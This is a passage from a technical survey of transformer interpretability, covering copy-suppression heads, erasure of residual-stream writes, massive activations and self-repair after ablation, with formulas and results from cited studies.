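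They then compared the model's output probabilities with and without the ablation. If $\pi$ is the clean distribution over next tokens and $\pi'$ the ablated one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi(t) \ln \frac{\pi(t)}{\pi'(t)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Let $\bar D_{\text{keep}}$ be its average over OpenWebText when only copy suppression remains, and $\bar D_{\text{mean}}$ its average when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect. The share explained is

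$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{keep}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%.$$

Keeping only copy suppression causes 23.1% as much divergence as removing the head's direct effect. The table compares this result with variants of the test.

| What remains of L10H7 | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Only the negative part along each attended token's unembedding vector | 81.1% |
| Only the vectors from strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
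| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |
| Full writes, with attention recomputed from unembedding directions alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and a fitted scale and offset for each token | 61% |

The first three rows use the head's real attention weights, so they test which tokens matter and what the head writes, but not whether the QK account can predict where the head attends. The last two rows test this, and the results are much weaker. The 76.9% is therefore good evidence about what L10H7 writes and weaker evidence about why it attends where it does. McDougall and colleagues also say that they can't predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head will suppress a token.

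The 76.9% should also be compared with the scores of other heads rather than with zero. Many heads in layers 9 to 11 score above 50% under the same kind of ablation, although L10H7 scores highest. The share explained also depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% of the absolute change in loss, where helpful and harmful changes can't cancel. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, so it misses cases where the head changes the logit of an unlikely token that turns out to be correct.

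### Why the head hurts on IOI and helps elsewhere

On the IOI task, the name movers copy "Mary", which is already in the context. This meets the conditions for copy suppression, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, even though "Mary" is the right answer here. McDougall and colleagues confirmed that the name movers cause this response. When they replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with its value on sentences with three unrelated names, L10H7 gave "Mary" only 0.08 more attention than "John", and L11H10 gave the two names almost equal attention. Because the negative heads depend on the name movers, they also contribute to self-repair, and they accounted for 39% of it in one IOI experiment.

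The head's effect on the loss depends on how often the copied token is right. Suppose the model gives a copied token probability $p$, the token is right in a fraction $q$ of such cases, and the head lowers its logit by $\delta$. The average change in loss is then

$$\Delta L = q\,\delta + \ln\!\left(1 - p + p\,e^{-\delta}\right).$$

Suppose the model gives a copied token probability $p = 0.6$ and a head lowers that token's logit by $\delta = 1$. This raises the loss by 0.52 nats when the token is right and lowers it by 0.48 nats when it is wrong, so the average loss falls if the token is right less than 48% of the time. If the token is right with frequency $q$, slight suppression (small $\delta$) helps exactly when $q < p$, meaning the model is overconfident about copied tokens. On IOI prompts the copied name is always right, so suppressing it can only raise the loss.

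Calibration measurements, which compare a model's probabilities with how often its predictions come true, fit this explanation. L10H7's direct contribution makes the model less overconfident and spreads probability over more tokens, whereas most heads do the reverse. L11H10 and a third negative head, L8H10, have the same two effects as L10H7. McDougall and colleagues also write that removing L10H7's direct effect makes the model underconfident. That is hard to reconcile with their other result, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident.

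L10H7 helps on average, but it harms almost as many completions as it helps, and most heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. It is therefore easy to find a task on which a useful head looks harmful. Another such task is predicting repeated sequences of random tokens. Induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the context, predict the right token there, and L10H7 lowers that token's logit. Researchers had described heads that do this as "anti-induction" heads. Across several model families, heads that score high on anti-induction also tend to lower the logit of the right name on IOI, which suggests one general mechanism instead of two task-specific ones.

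Why training produces such heads is still unknown. McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons:

- Very confident predictions gain little when they are right and cost a lot when they are wrong, so a head that tempers them is useful.
- Earlier components may copy too freely, because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again.
- When the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, each token tends to predict itself, and the head may correct this.

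The third explanation can't be the whole explanation, because copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The first two overlap, since a model that copies too freely is overconfident about copied tokens.

The evidence is also weaker for larger models. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test identified two of the three most negative heads on IOI. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, some heads suppress copied tokens on ordinary text, but their direct contributions are much smaller. On IOI, the Llama-2 heads don't divide into positive and negative groups. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them.

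### When the copied token is false

The same heads look helpful on a task where the context contains a falsehood. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer from the context (here "Google") to the true one on 96% of 10,000 prompts. They measured how much each component raised the false answer's logit relative to the true one's, and concluded that the heads favouring the true answer do so mainly by lowering the false answer's logit rather than by raising the true one's. The two heads that favour the true answer most are L10H7 and L11H10, the negative name movers from IOI.

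Ortu and colleagues interpreted such heads as part of factual recall. Copy suppression is a simpler explanation, in which the heads lower "Google" because it is in the context and the model is about to repeat it. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the context states the truth. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by multiplying the two heads' attention to the stated answer. On the original prompts, multiplying by five raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. But the heads suppress true copies as well as false ones. When the first sentence stated the true fact instead, the same change lowered the rate of true answers to below 90%, and multiplying by ten lowered it to below 70%.

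The original prompts also made the heads look better at recall than they are. In 62% of the prompts, the subject contains the true answer, so the model can copy it from there once the heads have lowered the false one. With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest, and on 45% of the rest it gave neither answer. When the heads suppress a candidate, what replaces it depends on the other components. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also found that even without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the dataset was meant to contain only facts that the model can recall.

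The pattern is less clear in larger models. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main results on Pythia 6.9B but found that the heads of Llama 3.1 8B are much less specialized. In Pythia 6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found two heads that support the false answer for some categories of fact and the true answer for others. Their average contributions over the whole dataset are 0.00 and 0.03 logits, so a ranking by average contribution would miss them.

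### How suppression develops during training

If negative heads form to correct excessive copying, copying should appear in training no later than suppression. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, examined training checkpoints of three Pythia models. Early in training, all three go through a period when they prefer the repeated name on IOI, which is the wrong answer. The 160-million-parameter model does worst at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it prefers the right name on only 32% of prompts. Its loss on ordinary text keeps falling throughout this period, so the problem is not visible in the overall loss.

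Copying heads are part of the cause. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that harmed the right answer on one set of prompts, then, on another set, replaced those heads' outputs with averages. This shifted the logit difference towards the right name in every model, by 0.80 in the smallest. When they changed the name at its first mention, where these heads read it, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, as expected if they copy it.

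They also identified the head in each of the three trained models whose ablation most reduced the preference for the correct name, and traced that head back through training. In the trained models, all three heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit.

| Pythia model | Head | Attention to the repeated name, worst point | Same, end of training | Effect on logit difference, end of training |
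|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | L8H9 | 0.009 | 0.934 | 2.66 |
| 410M | L12H12 | 0.062 | 0.336 | 1.76 |
| 1B | L11H0 | 0.014 | 0.527 | 1.59 |

At the worst point, these heads do almost nothing. In the smallest model, the head's attention to the repeated name rises from 0.009 to 0.849 within the next thousand steps, as the model starts to recover.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied the trained head's weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. In the smallest model, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85. Across the three models, copying this one head closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the worst point and the end of training. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, because the head's learned weights were enough to reverse the early model's average preference.

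Unlike L10H7, these heads help on IOI, because the name whose logit they lower is the wrong one. They contribute negatively to that name's logit and positively to the logit difference, so a list of negative contributions to the logit difference would leave them out. The attention figures don't establish that these heads perform copy suppression in the full sense, because a head that attends to any repeated name would produce the same figures, whether or not earlier components predict that name.

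The order of events is consistent with the theory that negative heads correct naive copying, but doesn't prove it. Dahiya and Blondin note that suppression may become useful only once copying exists, or that the training data may determine the order. Distinguishing between these explanations would require changing how copying develops and measuring whether suppression changes too.

### Suppression that follows a rule

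Other heads lower tokens that break a rule. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Each token places a digit in a cell, and a placement is illegal if the digit already appears in the same row, column or 3×3 box. Several heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one region of the grid. Their direct contributions lower placements of digits already there and raise placements of missing digits.

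To check that the model relies on this, Kniazev and Fijalkow mean-ablated three such heads at the end of the puzzle's clues. They measured the change in the logits of illegal placements in each head's own region and in a comparison region of the same kind.

| Region the head attends to | Change in its own region | Change in the comparison region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
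| Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The comparison region makes this a good test, because disrupting the model generally would have raised illegal placements in both regions. The ablation also includes the effects of later layers' responses, which the direct contributions leave out.

Unlike L10H7, these heads lower tokens other than the one they attend to. When a head attends to a 4 in one cell, it lowers a 4 in the *other* cells of the same column. The OV test for copy suppression measures only the diagonal, so it would miss most of this effect. Kniazev and Fijalkow describe what the heads write but do not fully explain how the heads select their regions. The same head raises some tokens and lowers others, so the sign of its contribution depends on which placement the analyst decomposes.

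### An instruction not to say a word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* studies suppression that the user asks for. The chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave one-word answers to questions, with or without an instruction not to use the obvious answer. Given the instruction, it still used the forbidden word in 44% of samples when that word was already likely, and in 5% when it was unlikely.

In the earlier figures for this model, attention opposes the forbidden word and the MLP supports it, whether or not the model obeys the instruction to avoid it. On prompts where the word was a likely answer, the MLP's contribution in the last of the model's 28 layers is 2.77 logits lower when the model avoids the word than when it fails to, while attention's is only 0.40 lower. Without the instruction, the contributions are nearly identical for the two groups of prompts. Successful suppression therefore appears mainly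 as a smaller positive contribution from the MLP, which an analyst looking only for negative terms would overlook.

The interventions also give little support to the idea that attention in a single layer suppresses the forbidden word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, replacing one layer's attention output at the answer position with its value from the run without the instruction changed the word's probability by at most 0.10. Replacing the whole residual stream after the last layer raised that probability by 0.38 on average in the successful cases. Attention in several layers could still suppress the word together, and attention at other positions could carry the instruction forward.

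Copy suppression may account for some of the negative attention contribution. The model is already likely to predict the forbidden word, and the instruction puts that word into the context. L10H7 activates under these two conditions. The prompts without the instruction never contain the word, so this comparison can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it. A third prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it would separate the two.

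## Components that erase what an earlier component wrote

Copy-suppression heads and late MLP layers that oppose the model's leading candidate both lower a token's logit. Other negative contributions are unrelated to predicting the next token. An early component may write a vector that only the next few layers use, and a later component may remove it. If the vector overlaps with a token's unembedding direction, direct logit attribution still assigns a positive term to the first component and a negative one to the second.

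Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components may clear out vectors that later layers no longer need, because space in the residual stream is scarce. A model has far more neurons and attention channels than the stream has dimensions. In what Janiak and colleagues call erasure, one component writes a vector, later components use it, and then another component reads the vector and writes its negative. This last component must write the negative because of the vector it read, so a component that would have written the same output anyway does not count as erasing the vector.

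### The projection ratio

To measure erasure, Janiak and colleagues use the projection ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

where $b$ is the writer's output and $a$ is either the residual stream at some depth or the write of a later component. (One passage of their paper swaps the two roles, but the percentages they report only make sense this way round.) When $a$ is the stream, the ratio gives the share of $b$ still present along its own direction. When $a$ is a later write, a ratio of −0.3 means that this component removes 30% of $b$. Ratios for several later components on the same prompt can be added. A cosine can't be used like this because it ignores length: a tiny write pointing exactly against $b$ has a cosine of −1 but removes almost nothing.

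Suppose, in two dimensions, that the writer adds $b = (3, 1)$ to an empty stream, so $\lVert b \rVert^2 = 10$. If a token's unembedding direction is $(0, 1)$, the writer contributes +1 to that token's logit, ignoring normalization. The table shows three possible later writes.

| Later write | Its ratio to b | Stream afterwards | Stream's ratio to b | Its contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
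| (−3, −1) | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| (−3, 0) | −0.9 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| (1, −3) | 0 | (4, −2) | 1 | −3 |

Suppose an earlier component writes the vector $(3, 1)$ and the logit equals the second coordinate. A later write of $(-3, 0)$ removes 90% of the vector, measured by projection, but none of its contribution to the logit. A later write of $(1, -3)$ lowers the logit by 3 without removing any of the vector, because it is orthogonal to it. A negative contribution is therefore not evidence of erasure, and a low projection ratio doesn't guarantee that a contribution is gone.

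### One head in a four-layer model

Janiak and colleagues looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers of eight heads and a 512-entry stream. On 300 samples of its training text, they tracked how much of each component's output survived in later layers. One head in layer 0, L0H2, stood out. The stream's ratio to its output rises to about 1 when the head writes, stays there until the end of layer 1, and falls to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2 have written.

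Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently write against L0H2's output. Together they remove a median of 90.7% of it. They remove less than 70% in a quarter of cases and more than 113% in another quarter.

To test for a causal link, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the value inputs of the erasing heads. This cuts the direct path from L0H2's output to the erasers' output. It leaves the erasers' attention weights unchanged, and every other component still receives L0H2's output. With the path cut, the stream's ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on this path. The ratio still fell in later layers, so other components probably erase some of the vector too.

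This is good evidence that L0H2 writes the vector and layer 2 removes it, but the evidence that other components use it in between is weaker. In an earlier account of the work, Janiak and colleagues wrote that L0H2 resembles a head that carries positional information, and that the amount of erasure seems to vary more with position than with the prompt. They did not establish which components use that information before layer 2 removes it.

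Erasure also distorts the list of contributions. At about 30,000 positions, Janiak and colleagues decomposed the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. They compared L0H2's contribution with the part of the erasers' contribution that comes from reading L0H2. The correlation was −0.702 and the slope of the best-fitting line was −0.613, so for every logit that L0H2 appears to add, the erasers subtract about 0.61 on average. Perfect erasure would give −1 for both. The erasers may leave behind the part of the vector that the unembedding picks up (see the table's second row), which could partly explain why the slope falls short of the 90.7%.

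If L0H2 contributes +2 on some prompt, the erasing heads add −1.2 on average, which leaves a net of 0.8 and a gross of 3.2. Most of that gross comes from a vector that is being removed from the stream. An analyst would have trouble spotting the pair in an ordinary decomposition because the erasing heads also have other functions. When Janiak and colleagues used the erasers' whole output, the correlation was only −0.159.

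Ablating the writer also removes the erasers' response, which is how anti-erasure neurons contribute to self-repair.

### A constant write that matches the right token

Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which direct logit attribution would be misleading. They found four tokens whose unembedding directions line up with L0H2's output. For each token, they wrote a prompt on which the model ranks it first.

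| End of the prompt | Top token | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class, after "def" | __ (double underscore) | get | 3.02 |
| "the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, L0H2 contributes substantially in favour of the top token. When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with its input on unrelated text, its contribution hardly changed on any of the four prompts, across 300 replacement texts. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of other heads that scored high on these prompts. L0H2's contribution is therefore poor evidence that a head in the first layer infers that a cupboard with a top also has a bottom.

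So L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about. Its contribution reflects the overlap between a nearly constant vector and an unembedding direction, and "bottom" happened to be the right answer on these prompts. If "top" were right, the same head would appear to oppose the answer.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement test alone doesn't establish this, because a constant push towards "bottom" can still raise its logit, as a bias term does. Combined with the erasure, the test comes close to establishing it, since layer 2 removes much of the push before the output. But with an average slope of −0.613, some of the push may survive. The safer conclusion is that the contribution overstates the head's role, because it includes output that layer 2 later removes and makes a fixed offset look like a response to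 the prompt.

They recommend combining direct logit attribution with interventions and testing prompts with different right answers, so that a constant contribution helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Averaging over these prompts removes the spurious contribution, but it can also hide real contributions that change sign. Changing the head's input on a single prompt avoids this problem.

### Signs of erasure in larger models

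The GELU-4L result concerns one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues say they don't know how far it generalizes. Studies of larger models have found many writes that oppose earlier content, but few of these studies apply a comparable causal test.

The oldest evidence comes from single neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the largest model, they found 5,351 neurons that activate only on one to five particular tokens, usually variants of one word. One such neuron activates on "weather", raises "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers "weather" itself. Over 80% of these neurons write against the tokens that trigger them. OPT's neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so this opposition depends on the token being present. Voita and colleagues compared the neurons'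 output vectors with vocabulary directions, but did not measure how much of any earlier write remained.

Whole layers show a similar tendency. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school maths problems. They interpreted a negative cosine as erasing existing features and a positive one as strengthening them. The cosine starts near zero, is briefly positive, then stays negative for most of the first half of the model and turns positive around the middle. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same pattern in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In 35 of their 36 measurements, the switch came between 56% and 75% of the way through the model.

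Csordás and colleagues mention two weaknesses of this measure. Models probably store many overlapping features in the stream, so a cosine doesn't correspond neatly to single features, and when a layer erases one feature while writing another, the cosine shows only the erasure. Normalization adds a third weakness. A layer that writes −0.1 times the current stream has a cosine of −1, but it only shrinks the stream, and the next normalization undoes that. A negative cosine with the whole stream therefore doesn't show that a layer removed any particular write.

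Csordás and colleagues also subtracted one layer's write from a later layer's input and measured how much the later layer's output changed. This shows whether the later layer depends on the earlier write, but it measures only the size of the change, so it doesn't distinguish a layer that builds on that write from one that erases it.

### Opposite writes and causal erasure

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares layers with each other instead of with the stream. In five of the seven model families, each layer's write tends to point against the previous layer's. The cosine between them averages about −0.2 and reaches −0.4 for some pairs, while layers further apart don't oppose each other on average. If two consecutive writes have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 is also a projection ratio of −0.2, so the second layer removes a fifth of the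 first layer's write, far less than the 90.7% in GELU-4L.

Chance can't explain these numbers, because the cosine of two random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional stream has a standard deviation of about 0.016. The opposition was also absent 5% of the way through OLMo 7B's training and had appeared by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's write, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion, so the link is causal. They suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones.

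Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, dispute that last step. They take the previous layer's write $v$, subtract it from the input of the next layer's MLP, and recompute what the MLP writes. This splits the projection ratio of the next layer's write $c$ into three parts:

$$\frac{c \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2} = A + C - D.$$

$A$ is what the next layer's attention writes along $v$. $C$ is what that layer's MLP writes along $v$ even when $v$ is absent from its input. $D$, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes along $v$ because $v$ is present. Only $D$ measures a response to the earlier component's write. If $C$ is negative, the MLP writes against $v$ whether or not $v$ is in its input.

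In five of the ten models with gated MLPs (the kind in most recent models), $D$ exceeds $A + C$ by 0.135 to 0.244, so the next layer removes roughly 14% to 24% of the previous layer's write. In GPT-2, the next MLP also damps the previous write, but $A + C$ is larger than $D$, so adjacent layers reinforce each other overall. Comparing only the directions of GPT-2's writes would miss this damping. In Phi-3-mini, adjacent layers oppose each other only after the analyst subtracts each layer's average write, so the sign can depend on this step.

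The damping is causal, but it isn't specific to the previous layer's write. In all ten gated models, the MLP damps that layer's write from another token at least as much. A mechanism that rejected particular features should respond most strongly to the write that contains them. Patrawala and colleagues measured a proportional response, which we should expect if each MLP shrinks most of what it reads, because doubling a write then doubles the amount removed.

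Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace the shrinkage to the activation function. A neuron in a gated MLP multiplies a reading of the stream by a gate, then writes its output vector scaled by the product. The gate's activation function, SiLU or GELU, is slightly negative when the gate is closed. If the neuron's output vector points along the direction it reads, an open gate adds more of that direction and a closed gate subtracts a little. Between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a given token, so the small subtractions add up. On average over directions, a gated MLP cancels 15% to 46% of what enters the stream, although it amplifies a fifth to a third of directions.

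This also explains why the weights seem to contradict what Csordás and colleagues measured. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classified the neurons of twelve models by comparing their input and output vectors. In the early and middle layers, most neurons that write along a direction they read would strengthen it, and neurons that would weaken it appear mainly in the last layers. But this classification uses only weights, and Gerstner and Schütze note that a weakly negative gate reverses a neuron's effect. A layer full of strengthening neurons can therefore weaken its input if most of their gates are weakly negative.

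To test the explanation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training two models while gradually removing the negative part of the activation function. Control runs used the same data but kept the activation function unchanged.

| Model | Adjacent-layer cosine at the start | After control training | After removing the negative part | Extra loss compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.184 | −0.170 | +0.021 | 0.165 nats |
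| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.222 | −0.181 | +0.148 | 0.341 nats |

The opposition disappeared in both models but remained in both controls. The models also got worse, so the negative part does something useful, or at least something they could not quickly replace.

By this baseline, a gated MLP that removes a quarter of some head's write needs no special explanation. To argue for targeted erasure, an analyst should show that the MLP removes more of this write than of a random direction or of the same head's write at another token. The decomposition does not separate attention's response to $v$ from the rest of $A$, so it can't isolate erasure by attention heads, which are the erasers in GELU-4L. Closed gates can't explain that case either, because GELU-4L's MLPs have no gates and the heads' response disappeared when Janiak and colleagues cut the path to the heads' value inputs.

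### Very large writes that late layers remove

The clearest candidates for near-complete erasure in large models are massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of the stream at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they appear in LLaMA2-7B at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified the sublayers that write and remove them in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), counting attention and MLP as separate sublayers. In Llama 2 7B, the 4th of 64 sublayers writes the large values and the 62nd writes values of matching size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the 14th of 72 writes them and the 70th and 72nd remove them. The sublayers in between typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those entries.

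Unlike L0H2's write, these values have a known use in the layers before they are erased. They dominate the length of the residual-stream vector, so normalization turns each affected token into almost the same vector. Many attention heads then attend to these tokens by default, which makes them attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested this by zeroing the first MLP layer's write at the first token in LLaMA3 8B, and the attention sinks disappeared.

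Whether the early write causes the late removal is less certain. The late sublayers don't write such large negative values at ordinary tokens, so they must respond to something that sets the affected tokens apart, and the large values are the obvious candidate. One could test this by deleting the early write and checking whether the late sublayers still write its negative, much like the test that cut the path in GELU-4L.

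These writes can dominate a decomposition at the positions where they occur. Sun and colleagues found that over 98% of the vocabulary triggers massive activations when placed first in the text, and that delimiters such as full stops and newlines can trigger them later in the text. If the affected entries overlap even slightly with the direction being decomposed, the early and late sublayers will appear as a huge pair of opposing contributions. Dam and Gopalakrishnan leave out the first token and zero the five largest dimensions before comparing layers.

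## Removing one component: why the effect differs from the contribution

One equation covers three cases in which ablating a component changes the output by less than the component's contribution. In the first, a later component stops erasing what the ablated component wrote. In the second, a copy-suppression head stops lowering a prediction because the prediction is no longer there. In the third, a backup head starts to write the answer.

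### The contribution-effect identity

Let $c_i$ be component $i$'s contribution in the clean run and $c_i'$ its contribution after the analyst ablates component $j$. Hold the final normalization scale at its clean value in both runs. Apart from constant bias terms, which drop out of the difference, the output of each run is the sum of its contributions. Components that come before $j$ don't change, because a transformer computes its layers in order. The effect of ablating $j$ is therefore

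$$E_j = \sum_i c_i - \sum_i c_i' = (c_j - c_j') - \sum_{i \text{ after } j} (c_i' - c_i).$$

Zero ablation makes $c_j'$ zero, which leaves

$$E_j = c_j - \sum_{i \text{ after } j} (c_i' - c_i).$$

A component's effect equals its own contribution minus the total rise in later components' contributions after its removal. A change from −3 to −1 and a change from 1 to 3 both count as a rise of 2. If later components depended on the removed component's output, their contributions fall, so the effect is larger than the contribution. This happens with the S-inhibition heads on the IOI task.

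*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component that reads the first one's output adds $-0.7x$.

| Run | Early component | Later component | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | x | −0.7x | 0.3x | |
| Early component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3x |
| Later component removed | x | 0 | x | −0.7x |

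Removing the early component raises the later one's contribution by $0.7x$, so the net effect is only $0.3x$. Removing the later component changes nothing before it, so its effect equals its whole contribution. Ranking the two by the size of their effects would put the later component first, although it contributes less than the early component it opposes.

The effect of removing the opposing component equals its contribution only if no later component responds. In GPT-2 Small, the negative head L10H7 is one layer before another negative head, L11H10. If L10H7 no longer lowers a copied token's logit, L11H10 has a stronger prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by hiding L10H7's output from later components while leaving it in the final sum. The loss rose, as expected if L11H10 then suppresses a token L10H7 has already suppressed. The rise was about half as large when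 L11H10 could still read L10H7's output, although the KL divergence from the clean predictions hardly changed.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues saw backup heads on the IOI task in 2022. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model and on a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each attention and MLP layer, they measured the contribution to the logit of the model's top token and the effect of resample ablation, which replaced the layer's writes with its writes on 15 other prompts.

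They expected the effect to be at least as large as the contribution, because an ablation removes the direct write and may also damage later computation. But the contribution was larger for most prompts and layers, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every layer's contribution after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Many of the late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit in the clean run, but lowered it less after the ablation of an attention layer that supported that token.

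Across all prompts, the total response was roughly proportional to the ablated layer's contribution. The relationship was strongest for attention layer 23 of 32, where the contribution explained 92% of the variance in the response. In the middle layers, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributed 2 logits had an effect of about 0.6 logits. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was early. When layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers.

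The MLP response is clearly a reduction in opposition, because the MLP contributions were already negative. The attention response is harder to interpret. Layer 20's total could rise because a backup head began to write the answer, or because a negative head inside the layer wrote less against it. McGrath and colleagues measured whole layers, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

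Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out because the model they studied was trained without dropout. They speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

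### Two negative heads on the IOI task

McDougall and colleagues measured the response head by head in GPT-2 Small. They ablated name movers on IOI prompts and compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. (Their text refers to all three name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9.) The share of self-repair that head $c$ accounts for is

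$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i \in C} (y_i - x_i)},$$

where $C$ is the set of later components. The shares of L10H7 and L11H10 add up to 39%.

The denominator is a net total, so, as with any net total in a decomposition, falls cancel part of the rises. Suppose two heads' contributions rise by 1.2 and 1.0 and a third head's falls by 0.2. The net rise is 2.0, so the first head's share is 60%, although it makes up only 55% of the rises. If the falls were large, a single head's share could exceed 100%. The measurements cover only attention heads, so the 39% appears to leave out anything the MLP layers and the final normalization restored.

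Much of the remaining self-repair comes from backup heads, which work in nearly the opposite way. They attend to a name less when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to the name more and copy it more.

Negative heads and backup heads also seem to read different signals. McDougall and colleagues took the change in the writes of the name movers and L10H7, removed the part along the right name's unembedding vector, and fed the rest to the later heads' queries. This made little difference to how most backup heads responded, so those heads must respond mainly to some other part of the write, which McDougall and colleagues did not identify.

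### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda then asked whether self-repair also occurs outside narrow tasks. They used resampling to ablate individual heads in several model families, on up to a million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's own contribution. If ablation lowers the head's contribution by 0.5 but the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In terms of the identity, self-repair is the rise in later contributions plus any change due to normalization.

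For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its contribution was largest. In every model family tested, many heads in the later layers had effects clearly smaller than their contributions. But the effect varies a lot between tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the contribution on a token barely predicts how much the logit will change after ablation. On some tokens, the response exceeds the lost contribution and the correct logit rises. A head's average repair rate is therefore a poor predictor of what ablating it will do on any one prompt.

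Rushing and Nanda traced part of the response to individual MLP neurons. When an ablation removes a write that a neuron was erasing, the neuron erases less, which they call anti-erasure. In Pythia-160M, they ablated head L10H11, looked at the tokens where the last MLP layer repaired the most, and picked out the neuron that repaired the most on each token. That neuron usually had a negative contribution in the clean run and a less negative one after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always contributed positively, so a decomposition by layer would have hidden these neurons' negative contributions.

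A few neurons can account for a large part of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's contribution on more than 40% of the selected tokens. The neurons involved change from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

The way the neurons were selected makes these results look somewhat cleaner than they are. Choosing the largest rise among thousands of neurons always produces a large rise, and it favours neurons that started out negative. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change by small amounts that largely cancel, so the top few neurons' rises can add up to more than the layer's total. Anti-erasure is a real part of self-repair, but there is no reliable figure for its share.

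### When only the normalization changes

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Attention and MLP layers in this model run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after these heads.

An ablation usually shortens the residual stream, because a head that supports the right token tends to write in the same direction as other components. The smaller scale then enlarges every remaining contribution. If $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are the scales before and after the ablation, the full identity is

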